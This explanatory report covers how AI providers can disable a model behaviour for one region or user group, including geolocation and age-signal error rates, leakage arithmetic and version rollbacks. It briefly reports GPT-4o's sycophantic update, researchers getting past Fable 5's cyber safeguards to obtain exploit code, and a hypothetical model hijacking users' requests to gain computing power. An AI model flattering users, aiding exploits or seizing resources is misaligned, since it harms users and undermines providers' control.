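# Switching off an AI model's behaviour for one region or user group

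## What a scoped rollback is and how a deployed model is served

A rollback undoes or disables something a released AI model does, either by restoring an earlier version or by adding a restriction to the current one. A scoped rollback does this only for certain users, places or kinds of use and leaves the model as it was in all other cases. A government might order a scoped rollback because its laws apply only within its borders, or a company might choose one because only some of its users, such as children, are at risk.

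A rollback targets a behaviour, meaning a kind of output or action that a model produces for some class of requests. Examples include editing photos to show real people in revealing clothing, flattering the user, and writing code that breaks into other people's computers. The covered group is the set of users, places or contexts for which the company wants the behaviour off, such as everyone in one country or every account holder under 18.

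People often use the same words for withdrawing a model, a feature and a behaviour, although the three differ a lot in difficulty. To withdraw a whole model, the provider stops serving it. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its Galactica model after three days (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023, *Deployment corrections*). Anthropic also withdrew a whole model when it suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and it restored the model worldwide on 1 July (Center for AI Safety, *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*).

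Engineers build a feature, such as web browsing or image upload, as a separate part of the product, so they can switch it off separately. A behaviour usually has no such switch. When an update made GPT-4o too flattering in April 2025, OpenAI had no flattery module to turn off, so it brought back an older version of the whole model. A provider can also stop a behaviour by removing the feature it depends on. For example, disabling image editing stops users from undressing people in photos, but it also blocks every harmless edit.

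### The path of one request

Say a user in the covered group uploads a colleague's photo to a chat app and asks for a version in swimwear. The request goes first to the serving layer, the software around the model that receives requests, picks a model version, adds instructions and filters the results. The order varies between products, but a request typically passes through these points, and a provider could put a restriction at any of them.

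1. The serving layer looks up the account and estimates the location, often from the IP address (the number that identifies a connection to the internet). The evidence a provider uses to decide whether a request belongs to the covered group is the scope signal. The provider can refuse the request on the spot. Refusing by place is geoblocking, which X applied to Grok's image generation in January 2026. Or the provider can attach a label to the request and let later stages act on it.
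2. A router chooses the model version. The provider can send the covered group to an older version that lacks the behaviour, provided that it has kept one running.
3. The serving layer places a system prompt before the user's message. This is a set of instructions from the provider or from whoever built the app, and the provider can add a prohibition to it for the covered group alone.
4. The model computes an answer from its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. A provider can train a model in advance to answer differently when it receives a certain label. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such training for users whom the company knows or predicts to be under 18.
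5. Safety classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models, read the request, the answer or both, and block what they score as forbidden. The provider can run a stricter classifier for the covered group.
6. If the model can use tools, for example to search the web or run code, its calls pass through the serving layer as well. The provider can withhold a tool from the covered group or stop a particular call. What remains goes back to the user as the reply.

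If the serving layer's lookup places a user in the wrong country, none of the restrictions (the older model, the extra instruction and the stricter classifier) is applied to that user. Adding more restrictions therefore doesn't help with errors in the scope signal.

Large products already have much of this machinery because they need it for launches. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a production assistant whose team released it first to a small share of traffic, then by region and language, and kept the previous system ready throughout the migration. Reversing this process would be close to a scoped rollback. The team also logs each component separately (planning, writing, tool calls and checks on the finished text) so that operators can find the one that failed and roll back only that one. This helps when the fault is in one component, but a harmful behaviour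 may come from combining a model and an instruction that each look fine alone.

OpenAI distinguishes between model-level behaviour, which comes from training, and system-level safeguards, which are added around the model. The company runs its main safety tests on Astra without the system-level safeguards, to see how the model behaves on its own. The distinction matters for a scoped rollback because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the provider. That copy includes the effects of training but not the lookup, router, system prompt or classifiers, which are on the provider's machines.

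### Leakage and spillover

A scoped rollback should turn a behaviour off inside the covered group and change nothing else. Leakage occurs when the behaviour still appears inside the group. Spillover is unwanted change, either in what the model does for people outside the group or in behaviours the rollback did not target. For example, a filter against undressing edits has spilled over if it also stops a swimwear shop from retouching its catalogue, even if the shop is in a country the rollback covers.

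A little arithmetic shows how leakage arises. Let *p* be the share of relevant requests that produced the behaviour before the rollback, and *q* the share that still do so where the restriction applies. Let *m* be the share of the covered group's requests that the scope signal misses. The leakage rate inside the group is then

L = m × p + (1 − m) × q

If p = 40%, q = 2% and m = 5% (invented numbers), leakage is 3.9%, and about half of it comes from requests that the restriction was not applied to. A perfect filter would still leave 2%. The formula also assumes that the missed users ask for the same things as everybody else. The true rate will be higher, because people who disguise their location to get the behaviour back will ask for it more often than the average user.

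Pushing *q* down tends to increase spillover, since a filter that catches more harmful requests usually catches more harmless ones. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025), which describes a commercial system for detecting and blocking attacks on language models, treats this as the main risk of updating a detector, because the new version may flag different things and disrupt customers' established work. The system's developers therefore release signatures quickly but put retrained detection models through additional validation. They can run several versions of the filter side by side and move customers over gradually. A provider could use the same arrangement to give one group a stricter filter, though the framework is designed for updating filters safely.

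OpenAI reports that, in its own tests on deliberately hard cases, Astra beats its predecessors on the combination of handling harmful requests safely and being helpful on legitimate ones. For a scoped rollback, someone would have to measure both safety and helpfulness twice, once inside the group and once outside it.

### Why ordinary software is easier

In ordinary software, engineers can switch off a feature for one region or user group with a feature flag, a stored setting that the program checks before it runs a piece of code. If the flag is off for one country, the code does not run there. Flags fail too, for example when an engineer forgets to check the flag on one route to the feature, but somebody can find the line of code responsible and fix it.

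The weights that let an image model undress a person or put them in swimwear also let it change the background of a holiday picture, and no separate line of code produces the behaviour. The behaviour is only a tendency, and its likelihood depends on the wording and language of the request and on the earlier conversation. Engineers cannot read the weights to confirm that it has gone. They can send the model many requests and count how often the behaviour appears, but the resulting rate covers only the requests they thought to try.

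Further training does not solve this problem. O'Brien and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that rewards a model for answers people prefer, steers the model away from dangerous outputs without directly removing the capability behind them. Context can also make a harmless-looking message deserve a refusal, and a rule applied to one message at a time would miss such cases. OpenAI tests Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence where typically no single message reveals the intent. It also gives the model what it calls safety context, a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations.

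Rolling back a model can also mean restoring more parts than in ordinary software. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists the parts a fix may have to change: prompts, safety policies, retrieval filters (which control the documents a model can look up), stored memories, model versions, adapters (small add-ons to the weights), tool permissions and data sources. Some incidents require deleting or quarantining memories, because a restored model that reads old notes about a user may resume the unwanted behaviour.

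*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives a similar list for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, and adds routing state and feature flags. It recommends that developers treat rollback as a tested recovery procedure, because restoring an old prompt may leave most other components unchanged. If an agent has already written to outside systems, some effects will be permanent. Rolling back for only one group requires two consistent sets of all these components, and every later update has to keep the two sets separate.

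### A toolkit from 2023

In September 2023, when GPT-4 was the model of most concern, O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wrote an early list of what a provider can do after releasing a model. They focused on catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. They call these measures "deployment corrections" and recommend that developers be able to restrict a model quickly for all or some of its users and functions. The table gives their five categories, and the right-hand column applies them to scoped rollback.

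| Category | Examples from the paper | Use in a scoped rollback |
|---|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Blocklists based on IP address or other verification; allowlists that keep access open for chosen users | Draws the line around the covered group |
| Access frequency limits | Caps on prompts, function calls, end users or applications | Makes a behaviour rarer but leaves it in place |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Output filters, less text per request, no fine-tuning (further training by the customer), removal of a capability | Aims at the behaviour itself |
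| Use-case restrictions | Bans on high-stakes applications, narrower versions of the model, limits on tools | Covers a context instead of a set of people |
| Shutdown | Removal from the market, powering off, destruction of the model, a moratorium | Has no scope unless combined with an allowlist |

A scoped rollback of a behaviour requires tools from two rows of the table, a user-based restriction to define the group and something from the capability row to act on the behaviour. The paper encourages developers to mix tools in this way, but its groups are people the company trusts, or people it distrusts because of past or expected misuse. A group defined by law, such as residents of a country, is harder to identify. According to a footnote in the paper, a company can identify its paying users fairly easily, but identifying the users of other firms' apps built on the model may require identity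 checks and data-sharing between the firms.

The paper's invented incidents show more about scope than its table does. In one, a company raises the hourly limit on prompts, then finds that people are using automated agents to run political destabilisation campaigns. It restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. In the story, this scoped rollback with an exempt group works.

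Another company considers limiting its model to trusted customers while attackers are getting past its filters. It removes the model for everyone instead, because the attackers could break into trusted accounts and continue. In another story, an automatic trigger cuts off all but essential users, who still get irrelevant answers to about 15% of their requests. The model turns out to be causing the fault by hijacking other users' requests to gain computing power, and staff shut it down entirely. Scoping a rollback by user helps only when the danger comes from particular users and outsiders can't break into trusted accounts.

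The scheme applies only to models that a developer serves through an interface it controls. The paper calls the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for openly released models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer also can't switch off behaviour in a stolen copy.

### What companies say they can do

There is little public evidence on whether companies can carry out any kind of quick rollback. The best collection is in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies and is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai completed the institute's survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

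On the question about emergency response, companies could tick up to five measures. Two concern withdrawal: a tested ability to roll a model back to a previous version "globally (within 12h)", and a tested ability to tighten safeguards and restrict specific capabilities "globally". The other three are a live drill in the past year, a written emergency plan with a named commander and round-the-clock staff, and a 24-hour line to government agencies. The institute offered no option for a rollback limited to a region or user group.

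Z.ai, a Chinese developer, ticked all five measures. OpenAI chose "Other" and wrote that it can roll back deployments globally and restrict functions such as tool use, citing the GPT-4o episode as its example. Anthropic also chose "Other" and referred readers to its Responsible Scaling Policy, compliance framework and transparency pages. The published table shows no answer from Google DeepMind or Meta, and the instructions allowed companies to skip questions.

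These are all self-reports, so Z.ai's ticks mean only that Z.ai says it ran the tests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), from the previous December, asked the same question and printed much the same answers from the same three companies. OpenAI wrote then that it had used its rollback mechanism "within the last year", and in 2026 it changed this to "last year". The survey requires a successful test within the past twelve months, and by the 2026 survey the GPT-4o rollback was too old to count.

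The questionnaire omits this option, but that doesn't prove that companies lack the ability. OpenAI can treat groups differently. Besides setting rules for under-18s, it has trained Astra to refuse more kinds of requests from users whom it flags as potentially high-risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also says that a group of testers would get the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions first. But OpenAI planned those limits before launch, for groups it defines itself. Removing a behaviour in one country at short notice, after people have started using it, is a different task, and no survey respondent claimed that a company can do it.

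## Deciding which users the restriction covers

A provider can restrict a group only if it can tell who belongs to it, and the information it has often doesn't quite match the rule's criterion. A law may apply to a country's residents, for example, while an IP address shows roughly where a connection comes from today. In June 2026 the US government gave Anthropic an order that depended on users' nationality. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it cut off everyone.

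### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong protections against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer protections, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive, which governments normally use to keep goods and technology from going abroad. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend all access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping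 US Order* (2026).

The government gave no details of its security concern in the letter. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, and disputed that the finding justified a recall.

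The shutdown took a few hours. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a blog post by the software developer Simon Willison that has the same title as Anthropic's statement, includes the log of a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model last answered just before 9:58pm Eastern. The next request failed at 9:59pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived, with an error message that recommended Claude Opus 4.8. The log covers one account, so other customers may have lost access earlier or later. The shutdown time it recorded is well within the 12 hours that the Future of Life Institute's survey allows for a global rollback, but withdrawing a whole model is easier than restricting it for some users.

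According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company went far beyond the order because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

Blocking every connection from outside the United States would have left the models open to foreign students, foreign workers and Anthropic's own foreign staff in the country, all of whom the order covered. It would also have cut off American citizens abroad, whom the order did not cover. Asking for passports would have worked better in principle, but Anthropic would have had to collect and check them before answering anyone's next request, for a model that it describes as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

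Business customers made it even harder to decide which users the restriction covered. Many of them reach the model through the API, the interface that lets one company's software call another's. A request from a customer's internal tool identifies the customer's account, but Anthropic may know nothing about the employee who typed it. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a company may make a "deemed export" if its foreign employees or contractors can use a controlled model, even indirectly through a tool that passes on their requests. Anthropic could have verified the person who signed the contract and still have served foreign nationals through the customer's account.

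If Anthropic wrongly cut off an American, it would annoy a customer, but if it wrongly let a foreign national through, it would breach a national security order. Because the second mistake was so much more serious, even a fairly accurate signal would have been hard to use.

Anthropic restored access in two stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and Anthropic restored it to them. This was feasible because Anthropic could list the approved organisations by name. Anthropic's post doesn't mention whether foreign employees of those organisations could use the model. On 30 June the government lifted the controls, so Anthropic never had to solve the nationality problem. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July, with an additional safety classifier, and Anthropic said that it would re-enable the model on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft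 as quickly as possible.

### IP addresses and other evidence of place

Most scoped restrictions apply to places, and the easiest evidence of a user's location to get is their IP address. Every request includes one, so the user has nothing to fill in and the provider collects no extra data. The provider looks the address up in a geolocation database, which takes a fraction of a second.

In *Lost in the Prefix*, Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026) tested four widely used databases on 37,302 observations of connections in 175 countries whose real locations they knew. Some came from RIPE Atlas, a network of small measuring devices whose operators report their coordinates, and the rest from internet speed tests in schools that take part in UNICEF's Giga project.

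All four databases put fewer than 1% of the observations in the wrong country. They were much less accurate within a country. The median error was 3 to 16 km on fixed lines, depending on the database, and 179 to 207 km on mobile networks. In Africa, 66–72% of the estimates were more than 100 km out, compared with 9–20% in Europe.

The researchers trace much of this to the databases storing one location for a whole range of addresses, even though a mobile operator may use a single range across a large territory. About 70% of the mobile ranges in the study spanned more than 100 km.

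For a national restriction, most of these errors are harmless. If a database places a phone in Abuja when it is actually in Lagos, several hundred kilometres away, it still has the right country. But if one US state bans a behaviour and its neighbour allows it, an error of 200 km can easily put a mobile user on the wrong side of the border. Nabi and colleagues advise other researchers against making claims about regions within a country for connection types with large errors, which is good advice for providers too.

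Wrong-country errors also cluster in certain places. Two of the databases each placed 167 observations from Fiji, all on satellite connections, in the United States. A restriction ordered by Fiji would miss those users, and one ordered by the United States would wrongly cover them. In Europe, the errors tended to be between neighbouring countries, such as German connections assigned to France. A provider that has to restrict one small country therefore needs the error rate for that country, because the worldwide average may be much lower.

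A bigger reservation is that the figure of under 1% comes mainly from people who weren't hiding their location. Nabi and colleagues excluded addresses that appeared at more than one site, because these probably belonged to operators' shared address pools or to virtual private networks (VPNs), which pass a user's traffic through a server somewhere else. Excluding them makes sense in a test of databases, but a provider enforcing a restriction needs to know about VPN users in particular.

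Buying better data helps very little. The paid version of one database had a median error of 17 km, compared with 19 km for the free version, and it was no better on mobile networks. Another database supplies an accuracy radius with each estimate, but the actual error was larger than that radius in 51% of the observations, so the radius is an unreliable way for a provider to spot doubtful cases.

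Providers can also use other evidence of a user's location. There seem to be no published error rates for using the signals in this table to work out a chatbot user's country, so the table lists how they are likely to go wrong.

| Signal | What it measures | Likely errors | Cost in privacy and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device location | Where the phone or computer is now | Some devices can't supply it, some users refuse, and the provider has to trust what the device reports | Can show a person's home to within metres; the user has to grant permission |
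| Phone prefix | Which country's numbering plan the number belongs to | People keep their numbers when they move abroad | Ties the account to a number and often to a name; confirming it by text message takes a minute or so |
| Billing country | The country of the payment card or invoice address | Free users have none, and one company may pay for staff in several countries | Little extra for paying customers, whose details the provider already has |

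These signals can all be accurate and still disagree. A German resident on holiday in Rome has an Italian IP address, an Italian device location, a German phone number and a German bank card. The provider should go by the IP address and device location if the rule covers people who are in Italy, but the phone number and bank card are better evidence if it covers residents of Italy. None of the four establishes nationality.

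### Declared and predicted age

Age is the other common boundary. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* explains that the industry distinguishes three ways to establish it. Verification relies on a document or another record, estimation on evidence such as a face or an email address, and inference on how somebody uses a service. The oldest method is to ask for a date of birth and accept the answer. This costs almost nothing, but a child can get past it by entering a false date.

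On 18 August 2026, OpenAI began moving under-18s worldwide into a separate version of its chatbot (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). OpenAI places users there by default if they say they are between 13 and 17, or if its system predicts that they are under 18. Adults keep the ordinary version. In the version for under-18s, the model should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or suggest that it has feelings.

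OpenAI predicts a ChatGPT user's age from the age of the account, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age, according to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics a user talks about. Predictions can change, so an account may move to the teenage version after months in the adult one.

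OpenAI has described the method without giving an error rate. The best available figure is second-hand, from The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system had at times mistaken minors for adults in roughly 12% of cases. The article puts the number of underage users at about 100 million a week, so at that error rate the restriction would miss about 12 million of them. The 12% figure predates the August launch, and the current rate may differ.

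Adults whom the system wrongly tags as teenagers are harder to count. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports some cases but gives no rate. OpenAI deliberately accepts some of these errors, because it applies the safer version when it isn't confident about a user's age.

The 2026 review *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* finds no clear data on how well age inference works and rates its level of assurance as low, partly because behaviour rarely separates a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. Inference is also slow to start, because the service first needs enough data about a person, and it is intrusive, because the provider has to keep analysing what its users do.

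The review credits inference with one advantage: it can run continuously and so detect when a child is using an adult's account. OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once an adult has verified their age. This is good for the adult's privacy, but a child who later borrows the account would get the adult version without being flagged.

### Guessing age from text or a voice

An app built on somebody else's model may have no account history, so it would have to judge a user's age from the conversation alone. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, tested how well this works. They generated 8,328 Chinese conversations and kept 1,665 for the final test, in which no speaker directly stated an age or school stage. About half of the speakers were minors. The adults were hard cases, such as university students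 or people preparing for professional exams, who use many of the same words as schoolchildren.

Their system has to tie each clue to the person speaking, so that a mother who mentions her son's homework doesn't count as a child. It found 90.4% of the minors, and 93.6% of the people it flagged were minors. The same language model with a plain instruction found 88.2% of the minors, and 83.2% of the people it flagged were minors. A safety classifier that the researchers retrained for the task found 53%. Fifty human readers, given 40 conversations chosen to include many difficult ones, judged 72.6% correctly on average.

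These results are good, but they come from artificial conversations, and nobody knows yet how well they carry over to real ones. The researchers say that no one should use the output alone to trigger high-stakes automatic decisions. An earlier, separate check decides when to guess a user's age, because the system shouldn't guess the age of everyone who mentions school. Even after tuning, this check missed about 14% of the requests that called for a guess.

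When there is too little evidence of a user's age, the system treats them as an adult, whereas OpenAI treats them as a minor. The default may matter as much as the classifier's accuracy, since many people ask a chatbot for a recipe or a formula and reveal nothing about their age.

A model that judges age from writing could easily mistake a studious teenager who writes formally for an adult. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six leading models three handwritten exam answers, by people aged 17, 28 and 45. The models attributed the 17-year-old's careful, formal answer to an adult in up to 90% of trials. When Lee asked for an age without offering a set of choices, three of the models never came within three years of the true one. The study included only three writers, so it can't give an error rate for teenagers in general.

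A provider has to decide how to treat every user its system can't place. The same problem arises when audio models estimate age from a voice. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) measures how often these models wrongly judge children to be over 13 or over 18. It calculates the rates without refusals, technical errors and unclear answers, and again with all of them counted as "child" or as "adult".

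### Identity documents and employers

A document check gives stronger evidence about one person but requires them to hand over more personal information. Adults whom OpenAI has wrongly placed in the teenage version can verify their age through an outside company, Persona, with a live selfie, a photo of a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days and sends OpenAI only a date of birth or an age prediction. OpenAI calls the process fast and simple, but TechRadar found users who saw it as an invasion of privacy. Adults who refuse the check stay restricted.

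OpenAI publishes no error rate for this step. Such a check would not have helped Anthropic in June, because it reports a user's age but not their nationality. Many of the documents that Persona accepts, such as driving licences, are also poor evidence of citizenship. A provider that wanted to sort users by nationality would have to ask for particular documents, and its foreign customers would have little reason to cooperate.

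For business customers, the provider can check the company instead of each user. It already has a contract and an invoice address, so checking the company's name against a list intrudes little on privacy. Access to Mythos 5 was restored to selected US organisations in roughly this way. But an American company can employ foreign nationals or belong to a foreign parent. Finding the real owners may mean tracing several layers of holding companies, which takes much longer than an IP lookup. If the provider needs to know about individual employees, it has to rely on the customer to control their access.

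### Evasion during Italy's ChatGPT block

These error rates all describe people who are not trying to deceive the system. The best evidence of what happens when a whole population has a reason to try still comes from Italy. In the spring of 2023 the Italian data protection authority acted against ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked the service there for about four weeks. Other European countries kept it, so the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky could compare Italy with them.

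The study used a method called difference-in-differences. It measured how the output of programmers in Italy changed when the ban began, then subtracted the change among programmers in other European countries over the same days. The remainder should be the effect of the ban, provided that the output of both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The data came from GitHub, which records the activity of programmers who store and share code there.

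The first version of the study, from April 2023, followed more than 8,000 programmers hour by hour. Output in Italy fell by about 50% in the first two business days of the country's ChatGPT ban and then returned to normal. The researchers thought programmers had probably found ways around the block, as Discover Magazine's *How Italy's Ban on ChatGPT Revealed That Coders Already Rely On It* recounts.

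The recovery alone is weak evidence for this, since people might have gone back to their old methods or switched to another tool. So the two economists also looked at Google searches and at the use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from. They compared Italy with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries used to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban. The use of bypass tools rose significantly in Italy relative to this control.

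The current version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), is larger and its results are more mixed. It analyses the quantity and quality of daily output from over 36,000 users. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The early drop of 50% is therefore not a settled estimate of the effect of losing ChatGPT.

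The finding about bypass tools is more relevant here, but it doesn't show what share of Italian users regained access. People use Tor for many purposes, and somebody who searches for a VPN may never install one. The Fable 5 suspension provides no newer figure because it applied everywhere, so a false location would not have given anyone access.

Italy also lost an entire service. If a provider removes only one behaviour and leaves the rest of the chatbot working, most people will have no reason to evade the restriction. Fewer people should evade it, but a larger share of those who do will want that behaviour.

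### How much of the behaviour remains

The leakage formula from the first section shows what missed users do to the result. Here *m* is the share of the group that the signal misses, *b* the rate without the restriction and *r* the rate with it:

rate left in the group = m × b + (1 − m) × r

Suppose the signal misses 5% of the group, the behaviour appears in 40% of relevant requests without the restriction, and the restriction cuts this to 1%. The missed users contribute 0.05 × 40% = 2% to the group's overall rate, and the rest of the group contributes 0.95 × 1% = 0.95%. The overall rate is 2.95%, and about two thirds of it comes from the missed users.

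This affects where a provider should focus its effort. Halving the share of missed users would lower the total to about 1.98%, slightly below the 2% that a perfect restriction would leave. The Wall Street Journal reported that 12% of minors on ChatGPT were missed. At that rate, the total would be about 5.7%, and missed users would account for more than four fifths of it.

The formula is about right for accidental errors, such as when a database puts a satellite connection in the wrong country. When people evade the signal to get the behaviour back, the true rate is higher, and the difference can be large.

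Suppose the missed users word their requests so that 80% produce the behaviour, twice the average. Their contribution doubles to 4%, and the total rises to 4.95%. They may also ask more often. If this 5% of users sends 15% of the relevant requests, the total becomes 0.15 × 80% + 0.85 × 1%, or 12.85%. The rate inside the group is then more than four times what the simple formula gave, even though the restriction works as well as before on everyone it reaches. So *m* should be a share of requests, weighted towards the people who want the behaviour, because a share of accounts will usually be too low.

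### Wrong inclusions when the group is small

A provider can catch more of the covered group by restricting people on weaker evidence, but it will also restrict more people outside the group. The number of people wrongly restricted depends heavily on the group's size.

Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 1 million belong to the covered group. The signal it uses to identify them catches 95% of the group and wrongly includes 1% of everyone else. The service would then restrict 950,000 people correctly and 990,000 of the other 99 million wrongly, so slightly more than half of the people it restricts would be outside the covered group. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. If the covered group were half of all users, the service would restrict 47.5 million people correctly and 500,000 wrongly using the same signal, and only about one restriction in a hundred would be a mistake.

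To make nine out of ten restrictions correct in the smaller group, the provider would have to cut wrong inclusions from 1% to about 0.1%. Few of the age signals come close to that. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, 93.6% of the flags were right, but half the speakers were minors. Their figures imply that the system flagged about 6% of the adults. With the same error rates, only about 62% of the flags would be right on a service where one user in ten is a minor.

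Location errors are less of a problem here. If a database puts 1% of users in the wrong country, it spreads them over many countries, so only some of them are placed in the restricted one. The exceptions are small countries beside large ones, which can be wrongly assigned many of their neighbour's users relative to their own population.

Combining two signals reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose a second signal has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent. If the provider restricts anyone whom either signal identifies, it restricts 997,500 of the million users it should, but also about 1.97 million others. If it requires both signals to agree, wrong inclusions fall to 9,900, but the number of users correctly restricted falls to 902,500. In practice the gain will be smaller, because signals tend to be wrong about the same users. For instance, a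 traveller's IP address and device location both point to the country they are visiting.

OpenAI's arrangement for teenagers is another compromise. It makes a rough guess about every account and offers a stronger check to adults who object. In the example with 1 million covered users, the 990,000 wrongly restricted people could use such a check to have the restriction lifted. If 60% of them did, 396,000 would remain restricted, including everyone who preferred not to show a face or an ID to an unfamiliar company. The check would not catch the 50,000 covered users whom the signal missed, because nobody would ask them for proof.

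## Switching versions, filters and instructions for one group

Once a provider has identified the covered group, the quickest ways to change the model's behaviour for that group work without changing the model's weights. The provider can send the group's requests to another version of the model, run a stricter filter on them or add an instruction to them.

### Sending the group to another version

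In version routing, the provider sends the covered group's requests to a different version of the model and everyone else's to the current one. The provider can log which version answered each request, so it can be certain the switch happened, but whether the behaviour is gone depends on the version that now serves the group.

The best-documented version rollback is OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. It applied to all users, but it shows how long the steps take and what else a rollback removes along with the unwanted behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

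OpenAI watched early use for two days and decided by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. That is about twice the 12 hours in the Future of Life Institute's survey, even though OpenAI already had the old version. Part of the delay was caution, so it might have moved faster in an emergency.

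The rollback also removed changes that OpenAI wanted to keep. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 25 April list improvements to when GPT-4o saved memories and how well it solved science and maths problems. Other changes brought in fresher data and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they might have caused the flattery. OpenAI had merged them all into a single model before release, so it couldn't remove the flattery and keep the better memory.

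Users lose little when a provider moves them back to a version from a few days earlier, but they can lose a lot when it goes back several months. In January 2025 OpenAI moved the end of GPT-4o's training data from November 2023 to June 2024, so users returned to a version from before that update would get a model whose knowledge ended seven months earlier. In October 2025 it updated GPT-5 Instant, then its fast everyday model, to recognise signs of mental distress better. If a provider moved one country's users to a version from before such an update to fix an unrelated problem with photo editing, their chatbot would be worse at recognising when somebody is in crisis.

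The older version may also have the behaviour, at a lower rate that may still be well above zero. OpenAI says its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while before the April update, and it describes the restored version as having "more balanced responses". If the model has behaved this way since launch, the provider has no unaffected version to restore and must send the group to a different model, usually a weaker one.

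Providers also withdraw old versions. OpenAI removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026 and moved existing conversations to their successors. In May it gave users 90 days' notice of the removal of its o3 model and 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5. A model removed from the chat app may still exist. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it left the API unchanged at the time. But before a provider could move a whole country onto a version it had stopped serving to the public, it would have to find computing capacity for that version and test it with the current tools and filters.

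### Version changes for some users only

For a few hours, the GPT-4o rollback covered only free users. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reproduces a post of 29 April in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the update was "100% rolled back for free users" and that paid users would follow, hopefully later that day. The Decoder (2025) reports that the change for free users happened overnight. OpenAI could therefore switch versions by account type, although it did so only to stage a rollback meant for everybody.

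OpenAI has since withdrawn features from free users and left them in place for others. When it launched GPT-5, an automatic switch sent harder questions to a slower model that reasons before it answers. On 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed the switch for users on the free plan and on Go, a cheaper subscription, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Those users then got GPT-5.2 Instant by default and had to select the reasoning model from a menu. OpenAI said the change gave people more choice. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, which credits Wired with spotting the change, presents it as a way to save money.

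Whatever the motive, this was a rollback limited to one group, which OpenAI could easily identify because it knows which plan every account is on. But OpenAI withdrew a rule in the serving layer, so nobody had to find the unwanted behaviour inside a model.

In May 2026 OpenAI removed canvas, a workspace for editing text and code beside the chat, from GPT-5.5. Paying users could keep canvas for a limited time by choosing an older model, but they had to give up everything new in GPT-5.5. The GPT-4o rollback involved the same trade-off, except that its purpose was to remove a behaviour rather than keep a feature.

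Choosing which version, filters or instructions a group gets is a product decision. Replika, an app whose users talk to an artificial companion, is the clearest example of versions split by group over a behaviour that worried people. In February 2023 the company introduced filters that made the companions shut down sexual conversations, as Motherboard (2023) reports. Many users had come to treat the companions as partners, and the change set off mental health crises for some of them. The next month the company let users switch back to the old version, but only if their accounts dated from before 1 February 2023.

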